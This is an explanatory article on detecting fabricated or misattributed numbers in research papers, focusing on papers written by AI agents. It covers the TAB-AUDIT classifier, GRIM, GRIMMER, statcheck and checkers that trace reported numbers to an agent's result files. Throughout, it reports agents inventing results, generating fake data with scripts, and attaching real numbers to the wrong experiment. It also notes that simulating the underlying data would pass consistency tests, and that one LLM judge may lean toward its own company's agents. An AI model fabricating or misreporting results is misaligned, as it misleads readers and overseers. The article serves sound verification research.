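They first created a data set called FabTab. The genuine half consists of recent papers on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. For the fabricated half, they gave GPT-4o the abstracts of related papers and asked it to write a complete new paper, including results tables. Nobody ran any experiments, so all the results were invented.

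| | Human-written papers | AI-fabricated papers | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (GPT-4o) | 1,012 | 976 | 5,284 |
| Separate test set (GPT-5.2) | 203 | 197 | 1,324 |

People found the fakes hard to recognize. Three doctoral students in computer science judged 50 tables, half of them fabricated, and achieved an AUC of 0.66. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 0.66 is a rough estimate because there were only three volunteers.

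TAB-AUDIT begins by making three versions of each table. One contains the title, headings and row labels, with a placeholder for every number. Another contains only the numbers, split into single digits, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4". The third contains everything. An observer model, which is an ordinary language model such as the old GPT-2 that played no part in writing the papers, is then used to measure how predictable the text in each version is.

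The measure is perplexity. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_n, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i).

If the observer gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of one tenth, as it would when guessing digits blindly, the perplexity is 10. The more predictable the text is, the lower its perplexity.

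TAB-AUDIT subtracts the perplexity of a table's words from that of its digits. If the difference is D, the feature is log(1 + |D|), with a minus sign when D is negative. The idea is that a model can easily imitate the headings of a typical results table but has more trouble imitating the numbers, because no experiment produced them, so a fabricated table should have ordinary words and relatively surprising digits. Comparing two versions of the same table also removes some of the effect of its topic.

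The detector also uses the table's shape, such as the number of rows and columns, and several statistics of its numbers. Some of these differ noticeably between the two groups.

| Average per table | Human-written | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers equal to the most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Share of columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Sortedness of columns (1 = fully sorted) | 0.75 | 0.81 |
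| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of rows where one value is the difference of two others | 50% | 24% |

The invented tables are tidier and more repetitive. Some of the repetition may come from rounding, because numbers with fewer decimal places match more often. Individual tables also vary a lot. The share of repeated values, for example, has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in both groups, which is larger than the gap between their averages.

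Finally, the detector takes the median of each feature over all the tables in a paper and passes the medians to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Huang and colleagues trained it on 1,490 papers. They set the threshold for flagging a paper so that about 5% of the human-written papers in a validation set would exceed it. There were only 51 of these, so the threshold depends on the two or three with the highest scores.

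### A new model lowers the catch rate

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.987 on new papers by GPT-4o and caught 93% of the fabricated papers. On papers by GPT-5.2, which it was not trained on, the AUROC fell to 0.883 and the detector caught 22% of the fabricated papers. The actual false-alarm rate was 5.4% in both tests.

The AUROC of 0.883 measures how well the scores rank all papers. Most GPT-5.2 papers scored higher than most human-written ones, but only 22% scored above the threshold, which 5% of human-written papers also exceeded. The catch rate at that threshold matters more to an editor who must keep false accusations rare. If one submission in ten were fabricated, about two thirds of the flags would be correct with GPT-4o fabrications, and less than a third with GPT-5.2 fabrications.

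The 22% figure is also unstable. In the main experiment, a simpler detector that used only perplexity, with a Llama model as the observer, caught 10% of GPT-5.2 papers at an actual false-alarm rate of 4%. In a supplementary experiment with different training samples, the same kind of detector caught 90%, but at a false-alarm rate of 15%. The thresholds in both experiments were meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5%.

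Huang and colleagues also ran the full detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and it flagged 17 (1.2%). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would have flagged about 73 even if every paper were genuine. The threshold evidently produces a different false-alarm rate on published conference papers than on the papers used to set it, so the 17 flags can't be used to estimate how many of the papers are fabricated. Huang and colleagues treat the flags only as a way to choose papers for manual review.

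### Fabrication or AI authorship

Even the 93% may measure how well a classifier recognizes AI output, not how well it detects fabrication. In FabTab, every fabricated paper comes from an AI model and every genuine paper from humans, so a classifier can separate the two groups just by learning how GPT-4o lays out a table.

The detector's own results suggest that this is largely what happened. Huang and colleagues call the gap between words and digits their key feature, but on its own it reaches an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the observer. The shape of the tables alone reaches 0.963, almost as much as the full detector. The shape is good evidence that one model wrote all the papers from the same template, but it is poor evidence of fabrication, because an agent can invent numbers for a table with eight rows as easily as for one with four.

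Some of the other features more plausibly detect invention. Real results are often uneven, with a method doing better on one test and worse on another, while invented results tend to improve steadily down the column. But an agent that honestly ran its experiments might also sort its rows by score and round to one decimal place. FabTab contains no papers by honest agents, so the false-alarm rate for them, which matters most when checking agent-written papers, is unknown and could be far above 5%.

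The drop on GPT-5.2 papers could have occurred because GPT-5.2 invented more realistic numbers, or merely because it laid out its tables differently.

A fair test would have the same agent write all the papers from the same template, half with results from experiments it had run and half with invented results. If the detector could still tell the two groups apart, the signal would have to come from the invention. The benchmark papers that Lee and colleagues released could provide the half with real results, since agents wrote all of them and each has result files to check the numbers against.

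Such a test would still cover only papers whose results are all invented. Agents more often attach a real number to the wrong experiment, which hardly changes a table's perplexity or shape. Because TAB-AUDIT uses the median over a paper's tables, one fabricated table among several genuine ones may not change the score.

### When code draws the numbers

GPT-4o typed the numbers in FabTab directly. When an agent uses a random-number generator instead, as some of the climate agents did, the model's tendency to favor certain digits has little effect on the numbers.

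Suppose an agent writes a line of code that draws twenty accuracies from a bell curve with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The model has chosen only those three numbers. The random number generator determines the digits of the accuracies, and it doesn't favor 7 or avoid round numbers. Nearly all the values begin with 8, as genuine accuracies in that range would, and at four decimal places their last digits are close to uniform. They would pass a last-digit test however many the agent drew.

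The values follow the distribution that the agent selected, so whether a Benford test detects them depends on that choice, not on the patterns that *Benford's Curse* and the random-number studies measured.

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared real measurements of a short circuit with data from a language model, which either typed the numbers itself or wrote a script to generate them. The typed data had extreme outliers, with a kurtosis above 200. (Kurtosis measures how heavily extreme values weigh in a data set, and a bell curve scores 3 or 0, depending on the convention.) But code can produce extreme outliers too. Data from a script that the model wrote from a full description of the experiment had a kurtosis of 65, so outliers alone don't reveal whether the model typed the numbers or used a script.

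A clearer sign was that the scripted data were too consistent. Voltage, current and resistance in the real measurements departed from Ohm's law by about six thousandths of an ohm, because each instrument adds its own error. In the scripted data they departed from it by about 5 × 10^−17 ohms, which is within a computer's rounding error. The script had evidently calculated one quantity from the others instead of simulating separate measurements. A digit test on any single column could easily miss this, and adding separate noise to each column would eliminate this consistency.

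## Arithmetic checks within a report

Many numbers in a report depend on one another. A total must equal the sum of its column, and a percentage must match the count it came from. A checker can test these relations using only the document. Digit tests need hundreds of values, but a single number that fails an arithmetic check can prove that something is wrong.

### Adding, cross-adding and comparing

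Auditors add up the columns and rows of a table again. In this expense table, somebody changed one amount after calculating the totals.

| | January | February | March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | $420 | $380 | $510 | $1,310 |
| Software | $900 | $600 | $950 | $2,750 |
| Postage | $60 | $85 | $70 | $215 |
| Total | $1,380 | $1,365 | $1,530 | $4,275 |

The software row adds up to $2,450 and the February column to $1,065. Both are $300 below their printed totals, so the false amount is very likely the one where they cross, and the original was $900. If whoever changed the amount had also lowered both totals and the grand total by $300, the table would pass this check.

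Percentages and differences can be checked the same way. If a paper states that 31 of 48 runs converged (67%), one of the numbers is wrong, because 31 of 48 is 65%. The count may be the mistake, since 32 of 48 is 67%.

A checker has to allow for rounding and for different ways of expressing a change. Three equal shares, each rounded to 33%, add up to 99%. If accuracy rises from 81.3% to 84.8%, it has improved by 3.5 percentage points, but "a 4.3% improvement" is also correct, because 3.5 is 4.3% of 81.3.

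Comparing the text with the tables is particularly useful for reports written by agents, because the model often writes the same result in several places. An agent that repeats an experiment might update the table but leave the old figure in the abstract. The comparison won't reveal a wrong figure that appears in both places, such as a baseline's score that an agent copied into the table and then quoted in the text.

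### GRIM

Some reported means could not have come from any data. Nick Brown and James Heathers built a test on this fact and called it GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means).

Suppose 18 people rate something from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and a paper gives their mean rating as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 62 gives a mean of 3.44 and a total of 63 gives 3.50, so no set of 18 ratings has a mean of 3.47.

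Accuracy is a mean of whole numbers, because each test item counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On 250 items, 211 right answers give 84.4% and 212 give 84.8%, so an accuracy of 84.7% is impossible.

*The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) describes how to check a reported mean. The checker multiplies the mean by the sample size, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the sample size, and rounds to as many decimals as the reported mean has. If the result differs from the reported mean, the reported mean is impossible.

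How often would an invented mean pass by luck? A mean with two decimals can have 100 endings, from .00 to .99. The fractional part of a genuine mean of n whole numbers must be one of 0/n, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n, which makes n possibilities. If n is below 100, these are more than 0.01 apart, so no two of them round to the same ending. Exactly n of the 100 endings are possible, and a random ending passes with probability n/100. (The chance is somewhat higher when n is a multiple of 8, because some means then lie exactly halfway between two endings and a fair checker accepts both.)

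| Sample size | Chance that one random mean passes | Chance that five all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 25 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 3% |
| 75 | 75% | 24% |
| 90 | 90% | 59% |
| 100 or more | 100% | 100% |

For percentages with one decimal, GRIM can detect errors only below 1,000 items, instead of 100, and a made-up percentage for n items has about an n/1,000 chance of passing. A made-up accuracy on 250 items would pass about a quarter of the time. Many machine-learning test sets are much larger, and with 10,000 items GRIM can't reject any percentage with one or two decimals.

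The test also depends on knowing n. If one of the 18 people skipped the question, 3.47 becomes possible, because 59/17 is 3.47. It is also possible if each of the 18 answered two questions and the paper averaged all 36 answers. An accuracy of 84.7% is possible if the agent ran the 250-item test three times and averaged the results, since 635 of 750 is 84.7%. The test doesn't work on continuous measurements such as reaction times, or on scores such as F1 that aren't simple averages. A failure shows that the mean, the sample size or the description is wrong, but not which one.

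A failed check is weak evidence of intent to deceive, because honest mistakes are common. Crone and Green recount that when Brown and Heathers applied GRIM to articles from several psychology journals, about half contained at least one impossible mean.

GRIM can catch some fabricated numbers that a digit test would miss. If an agent's code draws twenty accuracies from a bell curve and prints them to four decimals, their last digits will pass that test. But if the paper says the test set has 250 items, every genuine accuracy must be a multiple of 0.004. A random four-decimal value meets that condition only 2.5% of the time, so nearly all twenty would fail.

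The check can occasionally catch a misattributed number too. A score of 84.7% is possible on 300 items but not on 250, so it would fail if an agent mistakenly attached it to the 250-item test. If both tests had the same number of items, a misplaced score would pass, because any score possible on one would be possible on the other.

### GRIMMER and standard deviations

GRIMMER extends the idea to the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. Anaya listed the variances (squared standard deviations) that small samples of whole numbers can have. He found that for samples of five or more, the decimal parts of the variances repeat in a fixed pattern, and each variance can occur only with certain means.

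The reason is that the squares of whole numbers also add up to a whole number. If n values have the sum S and the standard deviation s (calculated with n − 1, as is usual for samples), their squares add up to

Q = (n − 1)s² + S²/n.

Q must be a whole number. It must also be even if S is even and odd if S is odd, because a whole number and its square are either both even or both odd.

Suppose the 18 ratings have a mean of 3.44, so that S is 62, and the paper gives a standard deviation of 1.12. Before rounding, the standard deviation was between 1.115 and 1.125, which puts Q between 234.7 and 235.1. The only whole number in that range is 235, but Q must be even because S is even, so no set of ratings fits. Standard deviations of 1.11, 1.13 and 1.14 also fail, because their ranges for Q contain no whole number, but 1.10 and 1.15 are possible.

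The possible standard deviations are about 1/((n − 1)s) apart, so a random one reported to two decimals passes GRIMMER with a probability of roughly (n − 1)s/100, or 19% in this example. A random mean for 18 ratings passes GRIM 18% of the time, so an invented pair would pass both tests only about 3% of the time. Because the probability of passing GRIMMER rises with s, that test, unlike GRIM, gets weaker as the spread of the data grows.

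A related method, SPRITE, constructs data sets that have the reported mean and standard deviation, so a reader can judge whether such data are plausible. Crone and Green describe its use on a study from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab that recorded how many carrots children aged three to five had eaten. According to the reconstruction, some children must have eaten at least 46 carrots. Investigators applied GRIM, GRIMMER and further checks to four other papers from the lab and found at least 150 inconsistencies or impossible values. Journals eventually retracted 15 of the lab's studies.

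### statcheck and p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. They calculate the p-value from a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, a number that depends mainly on the sample size. Psychology papers print the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value, so a reader can redo the calculation.

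The program statcheck automatically checks the p-values in an article. It converts the article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018) gives the example "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The correct p-value is 0.06, so the result is not significant. The program marks this as a gross inconsistency because the error changes the conclusion.

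Statcheck allows for rounding. A t reported as 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom could have been anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from 0.0498 to 0.0613, so the program accepts "p < .05".

Statcheck's best-known result is about human authors and comes from *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015), which used it to extract 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles in eight journals.

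| | Inconsistent | Grossly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Articles with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |

Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Some authors may have rounded p-values down on purpose, but Nuijten and colleagues point out that authors may also check welcome results less carefully, or that journals may prefer to publish them. Statcheck also finds a gross inconsistency when the p-value is correct but somebody has typed an F statistic of 12.03 as 1.203.

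The main criticism of statcheck is that it can't handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests, or whose data violate a test's assumptions, often have to adjust their p-values upward. Many then report the adjusted p-value next to the original test statistic, so the two don't match. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) reports that statcheck extracted 86 of the 98 tests in one of Schmidt's own papers and flagged 18 of them. Four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms, mostly because he had corrected the p-values. statcheck also doesn't flag papers for leaving out a necessary correction.

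The developers replied with *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They reported that statcheck caught between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistencies, depending on the settings, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 4%. They acknowledged that corrections were more common than they had first estimated, but showed that these did not explain the high error rates in psychology.

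Schmidt answered that the true catch rate was only 52%. Both sides used the same sample of 1,120 tests. statcheck could read 685 of them and caught 29 of the 34 inconsistent ones, or 85%. Schmidt also counted an estimated 22 inconsistent results among the 435 tests it could not read. The 85% rate applies to results that statcheck has extracted, while the 52% rate is the one to use for estimating how many of a paper's errors it will find. Of its 48 flags, 29 were correct (60%), so someone has to check each flag before accusing anyone.

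Newer tests suggest that statcheck still fails to read some results correctly. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, ran it on 187 short strings. It misread R², a measure of how well a model fits, as a chi-square statistic. It also missed results with a semicolon instead of a comma before the p-value and results with square brackets around the degrees of freedom, so a report may have no flags only because statcheck extracted nothing from it.

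Statcheck seems to help authors who want to correct their mistakes. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that had adopted statcheck and two similar journals that had not. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used it.

### Little evidence on agent-written papers

Such checks are becoming routine for research by humans. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, is about to require a set of forensic checks called INSPECT-SR in all such reviews, according to the 2026 talk abstract *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*.

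No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often GRIM, GRIMMER or statcheck catches false numbers in papers written by AI agents. Alfaqeeh et al. and Huang et al. both discuss GRIM and statcheck as earlier work but did not apply them. TAB-AUDIT uses arithmetic relations between a table's values, but only as one of many features for its classifier.

Huang and colleagues consider the older tests unsuited to papers that a language model has written entirely, tables included. That seems too pessimistic about numbers that the model typed. A model may type a mean of 3.47 for 18 whole-number ratings without first working out a total, and the test would catch the error whoever wrote it, because no whole number divided by 18 rounds to 3.47. The model might also start from a possible total, in which case the mean would pass, and nobody has measured how often this happens. The fabricated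 papers in FabTab would be good for measuring it, at least where they state the size of the test set.

The larger obstacle is that GRIM and statcheck are poorly suited to most of what agents report. Machine-learning papers mostly contain tables of scores on large test sets, where GRIM can't detect errors, and few of the APA-format p-values that statcheck needs. Adding up numbers, comparing them and recomputing differences will probably find more errors in these papers than either test. GRIM and statcheck are more promising when an agent analyzes a small survey or a psychology experiment.

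### Consistency is not evidence of origin

Suppose an agent can't get the survey data it needs. It writes a script that draws 18 random whole numbers from 1 to 7 for each of two groups, calculates the means and standard deviations, runs a t-test and inserts the results into the paper. The means pass GRIM because they really are averages of 18 whole numbers. The standard deviations pass GRIMMER for the same reason, and statcheck computes the same p-value as the script. The totals add up and the text matches the tables, even though nobody answered the survey.

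The accuracies drawn from a bell curve failed GRIM only because the agent invented them directly instead of inventing the underlying answers. If its code had generated 250 right or wrong answers and counted the right ones, every accuracy would have been a multiple of 0.004 and passed the test. This takes one or two more lines of code, and an agent might well write them without trying to avoid detection, since programmers often simulate data and then analyze it.

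How much a reader should trust a mean that passes GRIM therefore depends on how the false means were produced. Suppose one mean in ten is invented, all samples have 18 values, and all the genuine means pass. If the agent typed the invented means with random decimals, only 2% of the means that pass are invented. If it calculated them from invented data, they all pass, and the share is still 10%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the same point about GRIM and statcheck, which test whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other but not whether the experiment produced them. Checking that requires the experiment's output, which readers of an ordinary journal article usually don't have but readers of an agent's paper often do, because it is among the agent's artifacts.

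## Tracing reported numbers to the agent's files

An auditor who doubts a figure in a company's books looks for the invoice behind it. Similarly, someone checking an agent's number traces it to the record that is supposed to support it, usually one line in a result file. The files can hold hundreds of thousands of values.

### Searching for the value

The obvious check is value lookup, which searches all the result files for the reported number. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.847 and some file contains 0.8468, the number passes. This search should catch numbers that no program produced.

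Matching reported numbers to the agent's files catches very few false numbers of any kind. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the method on numbers that people had already tried to trace by hand, and it accepted 87% to 95% of those that lacked a proper source. They also raised genuine numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, so that 0.4583 would become 0.4590, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

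The files simply contain too many numbers. Suppose they hold N values spread evenly between 0 and 1. There are about 1,000 possible values with three decimals, so a made-up one finds a match with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^N.

If an agent's files contain 3,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a made-up number in that range with three decimals has a 95% chance of matching at least one of them. A fourth decimal lowers the chance to 26%, but with 300,000 values it is nearly 100% even then. Real results also cluster, so a made-up number close to a real one is even more likely to match one.

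In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested how often altered numbers still match stored values, using ten code repositories that held between 3,217 and 579,052 values each. They shifted every decimal in the accompanying papers, most of them by 2.0, and 91% of the shifted numbers still had a plausible match, compared with 95% of the real ones. Their search was stricter than a plain lookup because the stored value's labels had to share a word with the text around the number.

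Lookup also flags correct numbers, because an agent revising a paper often calculates new averages and differences that no file contains. Nguyen and Bagci had two AI auditors label a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed. A version of their lookup flagged 1 of the 13 numbers (8%) that both auditors called wrong and 22 of the 193 (11%) that both called correct, which is no better than flagging at random.

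### Stricter searches

Lookup is more useful when the system controls which values count as evidence. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a paper-writing system that keeps a list of every value its experiments produce, sorted by experimental condition. The writing agent can read the list but can't change it. If a number in the abstract or results section doesn't match a value for the right condition, the system rejects the paper.

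When Liu and colleagues switched this check off, 3 of the 5 papers that an AI reviewer accepted contained values that appeared in no record. With the check on, a manual audit found no fabricated results. The team did not measure how many misattributed numbers get through, though sorting by condition should stop some. The check did pass one worthless paper, which compared eight ways of cross-validating a model. A broken experiment had logged a bias of zero for all eight, and the check accepted the zeros because they were in the record.

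*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds more specific rules. A reported gain must have the same sign as the logged one. If a table row names a log file, its numbers must appear in that file, and a mean and its ± value must appear on the same logged line. Any number with three or more decimal places must appear in some log.

On 18 sound reports with 289 such numbers, these rules raised only two false alarms. One was 0.425, the midpoint of two logged values, which the code had calculated but never printed. The other was 3.542, which the agent had quoted correctly from an input data folder that the program didn't search. Since the agents hadn't fallen into the benchmark's traps in any of these reports, the test measures the rules' false-alarm rate but not their catch rate.

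Yang and colleagues do report results on 16 other sets of files, but they could see these files while finishing the rules. The rules and a code scan together blocked 5 of the 7 defective sets, one of them for an unrelated reason. They also blocked 2 of the 9 sound sets. In one of the two defective sets they missed, a script had divided by the wrong sample size. The report matched the log because the log contained the same wrong results.

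### Matching the words as well as the value

A paper can report a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method when the agent's files list that number for the baseline. The claim-to-evidence checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built therefore compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It uses no AI model, so anyone can rerun it and get the same verdicts.

The program first extracts numbers from the paper's source. It keeps those with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent if they have at least two significant digits. For each number it stores the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It skips plain whole numbers because most are counts, indices or years, so it would not check the reported 400 training epochs against the 320 in the logs.

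Next it indexes the result files, labeling every value with details such as its column header, the field names that lead to it in a structured file, and the file's path. The index leaves out code, notes and copies of the paper, because an agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment ran. It also marks bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements, because summary results rarely come from there.

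A stored value u matches a reported value v with d decimals if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d).

For percentages the program also tries 100u, so 8.04% matches a stored 0.0804.

It then scores each match outside the bulk data. If C is the set of content words around the number in the paper and E the set of words in the entry's labels, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

The numerator is the number of words they share, and the denominator grows with the number of words they don't share. For example, if a number has 16 words around it, an entry has 5 words in its labels, and they share two words, the score is 2 / (√19 × √16), or 0.115. With three shared words, it is 0.177. The checker requires at least 0.12, so two shared words fall just short here. The number's own score, S, is the highest score among its matches.

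In a file full of similar results with similar labels, a wrong number could score well by luck. To guard against this, the program repeats the search for ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one:

v + k × 10^(−d), for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10.

The words around the number stay the same. The program then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / 11

and requires p to be at most 0.1. If no decoy does as well as the reported value, p is 1/11, or 0.09. A single decoy that ties with it raises p to 0.18, and the number fails.

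| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Certified | S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1 |
| Unattributed | The value matches something, but fails one of these two tests |
| Untraced | The value matches nothing outside the bulk data |

For example, one of the benchmark's papers reports that a "half-chain entropy" rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files match, and the better one is 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scores 0.38, and the decoys, whose values range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, all score lower. The checker certifies the number, and the human annotators also found that the files supported it.

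The other paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that works on raw sensor data. Value lookup accepts this number because it occurs 24 times in the files. But the entry with the best score is a training setting, not a result, and its score is only 0.11. The checker leaves the number unattributed, and the annotators agreed that it came from the wrong source. With one more shared word, the score would probably have passed the threshold, and only the decoys could have kept the checker from attributing the number.

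### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had annotators label 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out what the false numbers were. The annotators saw each number in context with its three best-matching entries and could open other files, but they did not see the checker's verdict.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
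| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | No entry supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | A setting, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) occurred in the files but belonged to another result. The share is 81% after correcting for the deliberate oversampling of certified numbers. Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average of several. Another reported an error of 0.144 for one method, but that was the error of a different method in the same experiment.

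Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly put real numbers in the wrong place. Of the 53 numbers, 47 appeared in the files, but this count alone can't establish their conclusion because an invented number would usually match something too. If agents had invented all 53, and these had matched as often as the deliberately wrong values did, about 47 would still have appeared in the files.

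The case for misattribution therefore depends on how closely the matches fit. A fidelity that equals the baseline's to four decimals looks like a copying mistake, but a gate multiplier of 1.57 that matches only a time of 1.57 seconds could easily be a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that only a few matches came from such unrelated lines, without giving a number. Misattribution is probably still the most common kind, though "four in five" is more likely too high than too low.

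The labels are fairly reliable, with some reservations. One member of the research team labeled all 256 numbers, and a co-author independently labeled 48 of them. They chose the same label for 94% of those 48. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89, up from 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original answers, 5 labels changed, all toward "wrong source", so some of the numbers counted as traceable may not be.

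### Catch rates and false alarms

Excluding settings and extraction errors leaves 211 labeled numbers. The checker certified 85 of them, and 78 of those were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). The team fixed the thresholds before labeling any numbers, so it could not have tuned the thresholds to the labels. On submissions the team had not used during development, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

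The drawback is that the checker certifies only about a quarter of all numbers. Of the 126 it did not certify, 80 were also traceable, so a reader who took "not certified" to mean "false" would usually be wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested an LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, as a verifier. They gave it the labeling guide, the text around each number and the same three entries the annotators saw. The comparison below counts a number as flagged if the method did not accept it.

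| Method | Unsupported numbers flagged (of 53) | Traceable numbers flagged (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| Value lookup | 3 (6%) | 0 |
| Shared words, no decoys | 45 (85%) | 63 (40%) |
| Full checker | 46 (87%) | 80 (51%) |
| LLM verifier | 34 (64%) | about 8 (5%) |

The LLM is much better at producing a short list of suspect numbers. About four in five of its flags were right, compared with 37% of the checker's. But it accepted 19 unsupported numbers, all from the wrong source, while the checker accepted 7. This is partly because the LLM accepted about twice as many numbers overall. The numbers it accepted were right 89% of the time, nearly as often as those the checker certified.

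The two methods work well together. Of the 129 numbers not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of these were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the checker to certify what it can, then the LLM to sort the rest for human review. The LLM's result may be somewhat inflated, though, because it and the annotators started from the same three entries. If the right entry was not among them, both could make the same mistake.

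Most of the checker's advantage over value lookup comes from comparing words. The decoys hardly helped with the labeled numbers, where they made the checker reject one more unsupported number but also 17 more traceable ones. They helped more with invented numbers. When given values known to be wrong, the checker accepted 19% without the decoy test and 1.3% with it. The full checker would therefore be unlikely to certify a value that an agent made up close to a real result.

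A decoy test that Nguyen and Bagci tried rejected an even larger share of real numbers. In their large repositories, it passed only 7.4% of the real values, along with 1.2% of the shifted ones. The two tests use different rules and papers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both teams found that a search strict enough to rule out coincidences also rejects most real numbers.

Traceable numbers often fail the check because of wording. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. For 13, it had found the right entry, but the score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several results at once. For 18, another entry scored higher, usually a log line or an entry with a vague label. For the other 6, a decoy scored as well as the true value, as happens in dense grids of similar results.

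Replacing exact word matching with a language model's measure of similarity in meaning reduced the number of certified figures from 57 to 21 at the same precision. The meaning of file labels such as "rel_l2_std" depends on exact abbreviations like "std", which is the only part that distinguishes a standard deviation from a mean.

### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on the whole benchmark. It finished on 99 submissions that contained suitable numbers. Most of the others had too many result files or files that were too large.

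| Agent | Submissions checked | Numbers certified | Numbers untraced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 4 | 76% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 63% | 0.8% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 8 | 14% | 1.0% |
| Six other agents | 80 | 8% to 17% | 3% to 7% |

The gap between OpenAI's agents and the rest is wide, but it may partly reflect how clearly the agents label their files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that in the labeled sample the checker certified 50% of the traceable numbers from GPT-5.6-Sol and 49% of those from the other agents. That comparison can't settle the question, because they aimed to draw about 40% of the sampled numbers from certified ones, which pushes the two figures closer together.

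The benchmark-wide shares suggest that the checker recognizes some agents' numbers more easily than others'. It certifies 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's numbers, so it must recognize more than half of that agent's traceable ones. In the labeled data, it recognizes about a third of traceable numbers on average, after correcting for the sampling.

Claude-Opus-5.5 is the odd case because the official judge rates its integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's, yet the checker certifies few of its numbers. The judge has only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it examines mainly the headline results. They also read 14 of the agent's uncertified numbers and found some that were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and others that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

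### A second judge

An LLM judge can also trace numbers by reading the paper and opening the files, but the verdict depends on which judge is used. In the re-grading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of 30 submissions and the official judge passed 6. They agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other 8, Opus passed 7 and the official judge passed 1.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. Opus graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once, and its verdicts can change from run to run. *Into the Unknown* describes a separate test on 52 submissions, in which Opus gave the same integrity verdict in all four runs for 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6-Astra, the official judge. A single criterion can flip the verdict on a whole submission. If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, a split at least as lopsided as 7 to 1 would occur about 7% of the time. The difference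 on individual criteria is better established, because Opus failed 5.4 percentage points fewer of them per submission, a gap that would arise by chance only 1.4% of the time.

Opus was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, whose failure rate on the criteria was 8.6 points lower under Opus than under the official judge. The difference was 3.8 points for the open-weight agents and 2.2 for OpenAI's. Opus might favor models from its own company, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant, and the judges ran in different software with different access to the files. Nobody has checked by hand which judge was right where they disagreed, so the true pass rate is unknown.

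### When no source turns up

A missing source is weak evidence that the agent invented a number, since the agent may have copied it from earlier literature or never saved it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not classify any of the six "not found" numbers as fabricated.

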